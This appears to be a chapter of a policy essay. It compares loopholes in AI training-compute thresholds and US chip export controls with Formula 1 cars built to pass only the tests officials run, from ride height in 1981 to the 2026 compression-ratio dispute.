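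A developer can also modify a model that someone else has released. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff, Zitong Yang and colleagues fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 56.7%. That contest has only 30 questions, so the gain was from eight correct answers to 17, but the model also improved on larger tests of mathematics and science.

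At their rated speed, those chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train the original model, or 140,000 times as many.

These experiments are all limited as evidence about thresholds because they measure mathematics and similar subjects, in which a computer can check the answer and reward the model for it. The base models had also already learned most of the necessary mathematics, so the final step, which used little compute, relied on an earlier one that used a lot. All four methods still depend on a large training run somewhere, but they weaken the connection between a particular model's total training compute and what it can do.

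### What the European rule counts

The AI Act partly accounts for this. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, define training compute to include everything intended to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Reinforcement learning therefore counts. But the threshold treats all operations alike, so a stage that adds 5% to total compute raises the count by only 5%, even if it produces most of the model's reasoning ability.

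In distillation, the recital's reference to synthetic data covers the compute a teacher model uses to generate its answers. By DeepSeek's account, creating its training examples took about 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of what it had used for the base model. Training the teacher takes far more compute, but the recital does not mention it, and a developer that buys answers from a competitor's model usually cannot find out how much was used.

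The European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 that include a separate rule for modified models. Under this rule, which the Commission calls indicative, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

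The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own customers, and most of what they do is harmless. But the limit is generous. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, another company could add almost 10^25 of its own, nearly the systemic-risk threshold itself, without becoming the developer of a new model. *s1* modified an existing model with less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation that model had taken. As at Indianapolis, a category meant for minor participants is open to anybody whose work fits the definition, and computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model.

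The compute count excludes inference. Ansari surveyed the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements in September 2026 and found no threshold regime that attaches duties to inference. Three instruments are a small sample, and only one is both binding and in force, but the definitions in California and New York also leave out inference.

The EU still has some control over a model that gains its strength this way. Once a model is over the threshold, its developer has to assess the risks of the model as people will use it, which can include long reasoning. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. This power is a catch-all, with the same advantage and drawback as the ban on movable aerodynamic devices. It can cover a small model that reasons for a very long time, but a developer cannot tell from the model's operation count whether the Commission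 will use it.

### Repairing the count

In 2025, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos described the problem as a set of legal loopholes, and Ansari uses their list of four. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or spend more on inference than would normally be efficient. Expansion means starting the larger model from the smaller one's parameters, so the larger model does not have to learn everything again.

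A fairly natural fix for the first three is to make each developer add the operations behind any model it built on to its own total, however many companies had contributed. This would stop a developer from resetting the count by starting with somebody else's work. It would also cover many trivial changes, since a hospital that spent an afternoon fine-tuning a model with 3 × 10^25 operations behind it would be over the threshold. The rule would therefore need to exempt minor modifications again, and developers could then engineer around the limits of that exemption.

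Accounting cannot close the fourth gap in the same way, because the extra inference happens after the count ends, and someone other than the developer may decide to run it. A developer could report how a model's test results improve as it uses more inference compute, and a regulator could judge the model by the upper end of that range. Capability tests are already the usual complement to thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues, in their law-journal article on compute thresholds, also want monitoring after release.

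Ansari looks instead for controls on inference itself, and assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it. Large commercial providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them. But Ansari assigned the ratings alone, except that a second reader checked seven, and a rating of "ready" means only that the technology exists, so it might not satisfy a regulator. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running its own models. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it, though a cloud platform's external controls may survive.

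Training is also easier to monitor than inference, the use of a trained model. A training run on rented chips is a long job for one identifiable customer. Inference involves enormous numbers of short requests, many from other programs, and inspecting them intrudes on the privacy of the people who sent them. A rule on inference would have to apply to the companies that serve models, and would miss models that people run on their own computers.

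All of these repairs depend on officials knowing the true totals. Ansari's earlier paper, on hardware controls, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own reports of training compute. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or to show that a developer had not used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

### The dispute over distillation

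On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

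Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

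Neither view rests on a published measurement, and each suits the people who hold it. If distillation is the main cause, American limits on chip exports may be working well, and the remedy is to guard access to American models. If it is a minor one, Chinese developers have found their own ways to get more capability from less computing power. DeepSeek's results from 2025 partly support both views. In the small model, distillation beat reinforcement learning by about 26 percentage points. But the large model, R1-Zero, made its biggest gain through reinforcement learning, with no teacher's worked answers at that stage. That fits the developers' account better, at least for early 2025, but it doesn't show what happened at six companies over the following year and a half.

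Distillation matters less under a worldwide cap than under a national limit. It needs a stronger model to copy, and under a national limit a company abroad can train one. If every country observed the same cap, the best models available to copy would be those trained before the cap and those trained with as much compute as it allowed. Copying them would make the cap harder to enforce but would not make the best models much better. Extra inference compute does not require a stronger model, so a developer that had reached a worldwide training cap could keep adding chips to run its best model for longer on each problem.

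## Limits that bind only under test conditions

A limit can fail even when everybody agrees on what it covers. Officials check compliance at particular moments, and a car may behave differently at other times. If they can measure its height only while it stands still, they can't enforce a minimum height on the track. A team can then pass every check and still use more of the restricted quantity than the rule-makers intended.

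If a rule defines a limit by a specific test, a car that passes the test has complied, however it behaves later. If the rule sets a limit but leaves officials to decide how to check it, they can argue that a team whose car passed has cheated the test.

### The compression-ratio dispute of 2026

Until 2025, Formula 1 engines could have a compression ratio of up to 18:1. The 2026 rules cut the limit to 16:1, which the FIA called a key target because it would attract new manufacturers. Officials were to measure the ratio with the engine at ambient temperature.

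Before the season began, rivals suspected that Mercedes had built an engine whose compression ratio met the 16:1 limit when cold but exceeded it when hot. Audi, a newcomer, probably led the complaints, and Honda and Ferrari joined it, according to Cleeren's *FIA announces clampdown on compression ratio tests from June 2026* (2026). Some reports also named Red Bull, which builds its engine with Ford. Mercedes called its engine fully legal, according to News4Jax's *There's been a change to F1's engine rules* (2026).

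Both sides could find support in the rules. The FIA's technical regulations, *Section C* (2026), require cars to comply "at all times during a Competition". But the article on compression ratio specified a cold measurement, so an engine that met the limit when cold arguably complied in full. The FIA leaned towards this second reading at first. F1GrandPrix's *2026 Engines, Mercedes and Red Bull are "cold turkey"* quotes the FIA confirming that both the limit and the measurement method were based on static conditions at room temperature.

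Very little metal separates the two ratios. The engine's six cylinders share 1,600 cubic centimetres, so each piston sweeps 266.7. If V is the clearance volume, the space left above the piston at the top of its stroke, the ratio is

r = (266.7 + V)/V

which gives V = 266.7/(r − 1). That is 17.8 cubic centimetres at 16:1 and 15.7 at 18:1. The difference is 2.1 cubic centimetres, less than half a teaspoon. Spread over a cylinder 80 millimetres across, it is a layer about 0.4 millimetres thick.

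Ordinary thermal expansion would tend to lower the compression ratio. The rules put the top of the engine block at least 168 millimetres above the crankshaft. Between 20°C and 130°C, that length of aluminium grows by about 0.42 millimetres, and the same length of steel by about 0.22. In an engine with an aluminium block and steel moving parts, the piston would therefore stop about 0.2 millimetres further from the cylinder head, and a ratio of 16:1 would fall to about 15.2:1. In a running engine the piston gets much hotter than 130°C, which offsets some of this. But if an engine's ratio rose between a cold test and a uniformly warm one, it would probably have been designed to do so.

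Nobody outside the manufacturers has confirmed such a design. F1i described clever metallurgy and expanding components, based on what staff had told their new employers. Gazzetta.gr's *Η FIA βάζει τέλος στα «τρικ» των κινητήρων Mercedes και Red Bull* relays a different account, in which a tiny extra chamber in the cylinder head connects to the main one through a narrow duct. The extra chamber adds to the clearance volume in a cold test but supposedly adds much less when the engine runs. By the arithmetic above, a chamber of about two cubic centimetres would be enough.

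The possible gain is easier to estimate. In the ideal cycle for a petrol engine, efficiency depends only on the compression ratio and on γ, the property of the gas that also appears in the restrictor formula:

efficiency = 1 − r^(1 − γ)

The table uses γ = 1.4 and the FIA's target of about 400 kilowatts for the 2026 engine. According to one press report, inspectors tolerated the ratio in the middle row.

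| Compression ratio | Clearance volume per cylinder | Ideal efficiency | Extra power from the same fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.0 | 17.8 cc | 67.0% | none |
| 16.7 | 17.0 cc | 67.6% | 3 kW |
| 18.0 | 15.7 cc | 68.5% | 9 kW (12 horsepower) |

The formula assumes instant combustion, no friction and no heat lost to the cylinder walls, so real engines fall far short of these efficiencies. The relative gain from 16:1 to 18:1, about 2.3%, is more useful but probably also too high. An engine that has to delay its spark to prevent knock loses part of the gain, and a higher ratio leaves less energy in the exhaust for the turbocharger. F1i's experts put the advantage at 10 to 15 horsepower and 0.2 to 0.4 seconds a lap, which is roughly what the ideal formula gives for an engine that returns fully to 18:1.

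The FIA and the manufacturers developed a method for measuring how the ratio changes between ambient temperature and 130°C. The FIA first proposed to test engines at both temperatures from 1 August. On 28 February it announced that all five manufacturers had accepted an earlier date, 1 June, and that only the 130°C test would apply from 2027. At the time, the calendar had seven races before June.

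Keeping the cold test for the rest of 2026 was part of the bargain. Autosport explains that with a hot test alone, a manufacturer could have met the 16:1 limit at 130°C and had a higher ratio at lower temperatures. In exchange for an earlier date, Mercedes's rivals accepted a test that they might also fail. The new wording also went beyond temperature, banning any part or arrangement that is "designed or functions to increase the compression ratio" beyond the limit in operation.

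Some commentators thought Mercedes looked less dominant after June, though its driver Kimi Antonelli won the championship. TheJudge13's *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph* (2026) notes that upgrades, circuits, tyres, weather and reliability also changed during the season, so the results don't show how much effect the test had. The FIA has not found that Mercedes broke the rules, either before or after June.

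The temperature of the engine during the hot test is also unclear. F1VILÁG's *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026), relaying Italian press reports on 3 November, claimed that inspectors had to let the cylinder head cool before they could measure it safely, and that they allowed ratios of up to 16.7:1. The regulation that sets the limit mentions no such tolerance. If the claims are true, they would help explain why the inspectors found nothing abnormal.

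The same reports described an agreement to monitor the engine as it ran, using a sensor in the combustion chamber, from 2027. Gazzetta.gr noted that nobody had announced this officially. On 5 November, El Motor punto Net's *No habrá sensor* (2026) relayed a report from the Spanish newspaper Marca that there would be no sensor because installing one was impossible. The published rules include the hot test from 2027, but the sensor remains a rumour.

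### Ride height and weight

Formula 1 faced the same problem 45 years earlier. For 1981, the governing body banned the sliding skirts that sealed the space beneath the cars and required six centimetres of clearance between the bodywork and the ground. The gap was meant to reduce downforce by letting air in under the car. Officials could not measure the gap at speed, so they measured it when the car was stationary.

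Three years after his fan car, Gordon Murray put the Brabham on soft springs that used gas and hydraulic fluid. As the car gained speed, downforce pressed it towards the track. The fluid could return only slowly through a small passage, which kept the car low through the slower corners. The car gradually rose on the lap back to the pits, so it had the required six centimetres of ground clearance when inspectors measured it.

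Nobody seriously disputed that the Brabham ran below the required clearance during the race, only whether this broke the rule, and the officials let it race. Other teams built lowering systems, some of which the driver controlled with a switch. Brabham's Nelson Piquet won the championship, and the governing body dropped the clearance rule for 1982. A year later it required flat floors, which reduced downforce far more reliably. Inspectors could check the floor in the garage because its shape did not change at racing speed.

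Teams could evade the minimum weight in a similar way, because officials weighed the cars after the race and let teams replace lost fluids first. In 1982, several teams without turbocharged engines fitted large water tanks, which they said were for cooling the brakes. Their cars released the water early in the race and ran below the 580-kilogram minimum for most of the distance, and the teams refilled the tanks before the weighing. Piquet and Williams's Keke Rosberg finished first and second in Brazil with such tanks. Renault and Ferrari protested, and that April the governing body disqualified both drivers. Most of the British teams then boycotted the San Marino Grand Prix.

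Two years later, officials found lead shot in the water tank of a Tyrrell. The team had topped up the tank during a late pit stop, and the governing body concluded that the car had been racing underweight until then. Tyrrell said the shot was legitimate ballast but lost all its points for the season.

The 2026 rules address both tricks. Cars must meet the minimum mass at all times during the event, and teams may add nothing but compressed gas during the race. Officials still weigh cars only occasionally, but a car that cannot gain mass during the race cannot be lighter on the track than on the scales afterwards.

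### Wings that bend

A rule requiring perfectly rigid wings would make every car illegal, because all materials bend. The FIA therefore pushes on the bodywork with a known force and limits how far it moves. Teams have an incentive to design a wing that passes this test but bends in helpful ways under the much larger forces at racing speed. A front wing that sinks closer to the ground can produce more downforce, and a rear wing that tilts back can reduce drag.

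For years the FIA's main response was to change the test. In 2010, after pictures showed Red Bull's front wing tips drooping towards the track, it doubled the load from about 500 newtons to 1,000 and the permitted movement from 10 millimetres to 20. A wing that passed the old test and bent in proportion to the load would also pass the new one, so the change could catch only a wing that became softer as the load grew. Red Bull's wing passed the new test. In 2021, the FIA stiffened the rear-wing tests and had teams put markers on the wings so that cameras could track their movement.

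In June 2025, the FIA reduced how far a front wing could bend under a load of 1,000 newtons from 15 millimetres to 10. McLaren, which was leading the championship, finished first and second in the first race under the new test, though some people had expected the change to hurt it. Every team had to stiffen its wing, and McLaren may have had the best car anyway, so the result doesn't show that flexible wings were worthless.

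In most of these cases, the wings moved on camera but were legal because they passed the tests. The clearest exception was in Abu Dhabi in 2014, when stewards excluded both Red Bulls from qualifying because the team had designed the front flaps to flex.

The 2026 tests apply 1,000 newtons to each side of the front wing and allow it to bend 15 millimetres. This limit is not directly comparable with 2025's because the wings are a different shape. The bodywork must also bend roughly in proportion to the load, up to the largest load it meets on the track. This rules out a wing that softens beyond the test load, but a wing that bends 15 millimetres in the test may still bend 45 under three times the force.

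### Ferrari's fuel flow

A sensor on the car can replace occasional inspections, but the limit then applies to the sensor's reading. In 2019, Formula 1 cars carried an ultrasonic meter that checked their fuel flow against the limit thousands of times a second. Ferrari took six pole positions in a row after the summer break, and its car was unusually fast on the straights.

Rivals suspected that Ferrari was sending extra fuel to the engine between the meter's readings. If the flow alternated evenly between 98 and 110 kilograms an hour, and every reading fell on the lower value, the meter would show a legal 98 while the engine received an average of 104. Red Bull asked the FIA whether a scheme to disrupt the meter's readings would be legal, and a technical directive that autumn confirmed that it would not. Ferrari was slower at the next race, in Texas, but blamed other causes.

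The FIA inspected Ferrari's engine over the winter and announced a confidential settlement in February 2020. After seven other teams objected, the FIA said it was not fully satisfied that the engine had always been legal but could not produce unequivocal evidence of a breach. Ferrari denied breaking the rules.

We therefore know that Ferrari was suspected, investigated and reached a settlement, but not whether it used excess fuel or, if it did, how. Ferrari fell from second in the championship to sixth in 2020, which fits the theory that it had lost an illegal advantage. But new technical directives also restricted engines that year, and the 2020 car had other faults.

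From 2020, the FIA required a second fuel-flow meter whose readings the teams could not see. It also cut the fuel a car could hold outside its tank from two litres to a quarter of a litre, which left less room to store fuel that had already passed through the meter and burn it later.

### Comparing the remedies

The most obvious remedy is to test a part under working conditions, but those conditions are hard to reproduce. An engine at 130°C on a bench is closer to a racing engine than a cold one is, but its pistons are not moving. If the small chamber in Gazzetta.gr's account exists and its duct stays open at rest, a stationary hot test would count the chamber's full volume. During a race, however, the duct might pass little gas in the 2.5 milliseconds that a compression stroke takes at 12,000 revolutions a minute. Testers would therefore need special procedures for cavities connected to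 the combustion chamber, which Gazzetta.gr reports are in the 2027 rules.

Continuous sensing removes the gap between the test and the race, but a sensor may not measure the quantity in the rule. A pressure sensor in a cylinder, for example, cannot measure volume. In the ideal case, pressure at the end of compression rises with r^γ, where r is the compression ratio, so it would be about 18% higher at 18:1 than at 16:1. But pressure also rises with the amount of air in the cylinder, which officials would have to know accurately to infer the ratio. Sensors also need protection, and the 2026 rules forbid teams to deliberately heat or cool the fuel-flow meter.

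A second sensor helps if it can fail in a different way from the first. Two identical meters that took readings at the same instants would miss the same pulses of fuel. A team would find it much harder to synchronise its pulses with a meter whose timing it does not know, even if that meter is no more accurate.

Rules that define a banned device by its function apply whether or not a test can detect it. The current fuel rules ban anything with the "purpose and/or effect" of increasing the flow after the meter. The rules on flexible bodywork go further and ban systems that the FIA merely suspects of circumventing its tests. Like the catch-all clauses on aerodynamics, these rules leave engineers less certain about what is legal, and officials still need evidence to enforce them. The Ferrari case suggests that this evidence can be hard to get. Competitors already had a formal duty to satisfy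 the FIA that their cars complied at all times, but the FIA settled when it could not prove a breach.

When rule-makers have a choice, it is usually better to limit something that stays the same between the garage and the track. Engine displacement and a flat floor are good examples, and compression ratio was too, as long as nobody had a strong reason to make it change.

### How developers count training compute

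AI developers calculate training compute from their own records. Inspectors have no instrument to measure it directly, so the counting method serves as the test. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow two methods, one based on the hardware and one on the model.

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, H is their rated speed, and U is utilisation, the average share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 has a rated speed of about 990 trillion operations a second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. If 10,000 of them run for 30 days at 40% utilisation, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. At 35% utilisation, the total falls just under the threshold, to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. An honest developer could easily be wrong by five percentage points if it estimated utilisation from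 a sample of the run.

The other method counts the operations that the model's design requires, usually by the rule of thumb of six per parameter per token. This works well for simple designs, but many recent models divide their parameters into groups and use only a small part of the model for each token. DeepSeek's base model for R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in roughly 2.8 million chip-hours.

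| How to count the training of DeepSeek's base model | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters in use × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 × all parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at the full rated 16-bit speed | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 35% of that speed | 3.5 × 10^24 |

The first and last rows are the sensible estimates, and they agree to within about 6%, so each is a useful check on the other. But the 35% utilisation is an assumption chosen to look typical, and DeepSeek supplied the figures behind both rows, so the check is more likely to catch a careless mistake than consistently falsified figures. The second row shows how badly wrong the simple formula can be when someone applies it to the wrong parameters.

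The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 might have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold. An error that large would make a racing limit useless, but it matters less for training compute because the threshold is such a rough guide to capability. If training efficiency triples every year, a 30% gain takes about three months.

Omissions can be much larger than errors in arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and may learn from only a few of them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a developer trains on one token in ten, it uses 20 operations per parameter to write the ten tokens and six to train on the one. The simple formula includes only the six, but under the AI Act's recital the other 20 should count too.

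To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. This can add about a third to the operations their chips perform without improving the model. A hardware estimate includes this repeated work unless the developer corrects for it, but the formula based on parameters leaves it out. The two estimates can therefore differ by more than the permitted 30%, even when the records are accurate.

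The AI Act defines its unit of compute as an operation on floating-point numbers, so on a literal reading, training with whole numbers would not count. California and New York count operations on both kinds of number. Developers have other reasons to keep using floating-point numbers in training, so the European gap is probably harmless for now.

The Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before a large training run begins, which gives it some warning. If the developer rents its chips, the Commission could later check the total against the cloud provider's records, but it has no equivalent check on a company that owns its data centres.

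## AI chips designed to fit export limits

Officials can check a chip more easily than a training run because chipmakers advertise how fast their products are. US export controls rely on this. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell China AI chips above certain technical limits, and officials have mostly reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal. Chips just below the limits need no licence, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has designed several products to fit under them, much as an engine builder designs for a restrictor.

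### The 2022 limit on two quantities

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in 2022. The rule restricted a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which officials calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip could reach that score with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The second was 600 gigabytes a second of interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. For both limits, officials used the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

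The interconnect limit was meant to restrict AI training. A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow links should be much less useful for it.

Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 on calculation and exactly 600 on interconnect, so it reached both limits. About a month after the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was making the A800 for China, with the same computing speed but links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, which followed in March 2023, was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and its speed at AI calculations unchanged. Since a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two measures. It chose interconnect speed because customers could work around slower links more easily than slower calculation.

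### Total performance and performance density

A year later, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, the bureau removed the interconnect limit, which was the one Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. The new test uses two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

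performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

The strictest controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A middle band covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. An exporter could sell these to China if it notified the bureau and the bureau did not object within 25 days. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

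A limit on TPP alone is enough to stop the A800 and H800, regardless of the speed of their links. The density measure addresses the workaround of buying a larger number of smaller chips, which nobody had yet needed to do. If Nvidia had cut the H100 into quarters, each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, which is under the 4,800 limit. But each would have kept the H100's density of about 19 and so would still have needed a licence. Nvidia would have had to cut the chip into at least ten pieces to bring the TPP of each below 1,600.

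| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rule. It has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, with most of the arithmetic disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is above 1,600, so the density thresholds apply, but its density of 2.9 is below both of them (5.92 and 3.2). The other part of the middle band starts at a TPP of 2,400, 32 above the H20's. The density rule still lets customers combine weaker chips but makes this expensive. Matching one H100's rated speed takes 6.7 H20s, which use 6.7 times as much silicon and nearly four times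 as much electricity.

Nvidia's products for China after October 2023 bunched just below the limits, as cars do at the notches in the gas guzzler tax.

| Chip | Limit it had to stay below | Its figure | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| L2 | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | TPP of 4,800 | 4,707 | 1.9% |

### Why the H20 was good at inference

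TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip running a language model often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters in use. If a model uses 70 billion parameters for each token, stored in one byte each, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes per token.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 296 |
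| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Time to read 70 GB of parameters | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Time to calculate one token | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms |

When the H20 serves a single user, each token takes 17.5 milliseconds, of which arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond. This is why it can produce up to 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100, even though its total processing performance (TPP) is only 15% as high.

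The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them but must do separate arithmetic for each. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous answers. The H100 is also much faster at processing long prompts and at ordinary training. But each user's conversation takes up its own memory, which the chip must also keep rereading, so long answers favour the H20 again.

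Reasoning models generate very long answers, and reinforcement learning has models generate many answers. Both became much more important in the two years after the rule. The limit on arithmetic did not change, but arithmetic accounted for less and less of a chip's value.

### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to 57 days on that cluster. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report of December 2024 puts the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

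V3's design relied heavily on the links between chips. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token uses eight of them. Since the experts are on different chips in different servers, data for every token has to travel to them and back. DeepSeek found that this communication would take about as long as the calculation.

The engineers first reduced traffic between servers by letting each token go to experts in at most four servers. Data crossed the slower network between servers once, then moved along the faster links inside the server to the right chip. The engineers then scheduled the work so that chips calculated on one batch of data while another was in transit, which hid most of the remaining delay. They assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks, or 15%, to communication.

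DeepSeek's engineers also saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, a common method that splits single calculations across several chips and depends heavily on the links Nvidia had slowed. In a 2025 paper on V3's hardware, they attributed this choice to the H800's reduced bandwidth. They did most of the large multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so it is the same for both, and a developer who learns to train with shorter numbers gets more from a chip without changing its rating.

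DeepSeek got about 35% of its chips' rated 16-bit speed in pre-training. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on H100s with full-speed links. Using faster 8-bit arithmetic raised DeepSeek's figure, though its model was also harder to run efficiently. Allowing for both differences, cutting interconnect speed by more than half did not come close to halving the useful work the chips did.

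### Did the controls help or hinder?

The controls may have made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips supports this, since it would have had less reason to do that work on unrestricted chips. But all developers want to spend less on training, and much of what made V3 cheap, such as using only a few experts per token, would have cut costs on any chip. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost expected from the existing trend. He supports export controls and runs a competitor, but given the efficiency estimates from earlier years, a steep fall in cost is unsurprising.

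The other interpretation is that the controls limited the scale of training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s and used about 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek did for V3. DeepSeek could not legally have bought such a cluster.

A developer with a fixed supply of chips has to work on efficiency. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to export until autumn 2023, so V3 is evidence about the looser 2022 rule and does not show that the 2023 limits failed. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the rated speed of its H800s.

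### From single chips to total access

In April 2025, the US government extended its licence requirement to the H20. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, so officials had begun to regulate features that total processing performance (TPP) doesn't measure. Three months later, the administration reversed the decision (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By then, China's government was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

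The next change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), went much further. Since 15 January, it has allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's computing speed but has more and faster memory. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the drafters apparently set the limit to fit these chips.

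The rule also makes it hard to design new chips for the limit. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter must explain any later change to the chip's specifications. This is rather like homologation in racing. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number of units shipped to American customers.

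Even so, the chips moved slowly. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. The obstacle was partly on the Chinese side, as each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them.

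Those allowances were large. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. But Technopolis News reported that on 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling the H200 in China (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

A limit on what a company may sell to China also doesn't cover chips that go to another country first. The most prominent recent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. It rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onwards, and Malaysia has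 opened its own inquiry (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Neither country has publicly established how many chips reached China.

Chinese companies could rent controlled chips from foreign owners instead of smuggling them. The 2023 rule required a licence to send these chips to a Chinese-headquartered company's data centre outside China, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance from May confirmed that this still applied. But a Malaysian or Singaporean owner could buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese company.

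A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the customer is American-owned. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect.

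The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster had 32 million TPP, so the rule would have covered it, but a developer with 758 H100s could repeat the V3 training run in about five months. The rule adds together the TPP of data centres that share work over a network. It does not obviously stop a Chinese company from renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That arrangement would be awkward for one large training run but would work well for inference, which splits easily into separate jobs.

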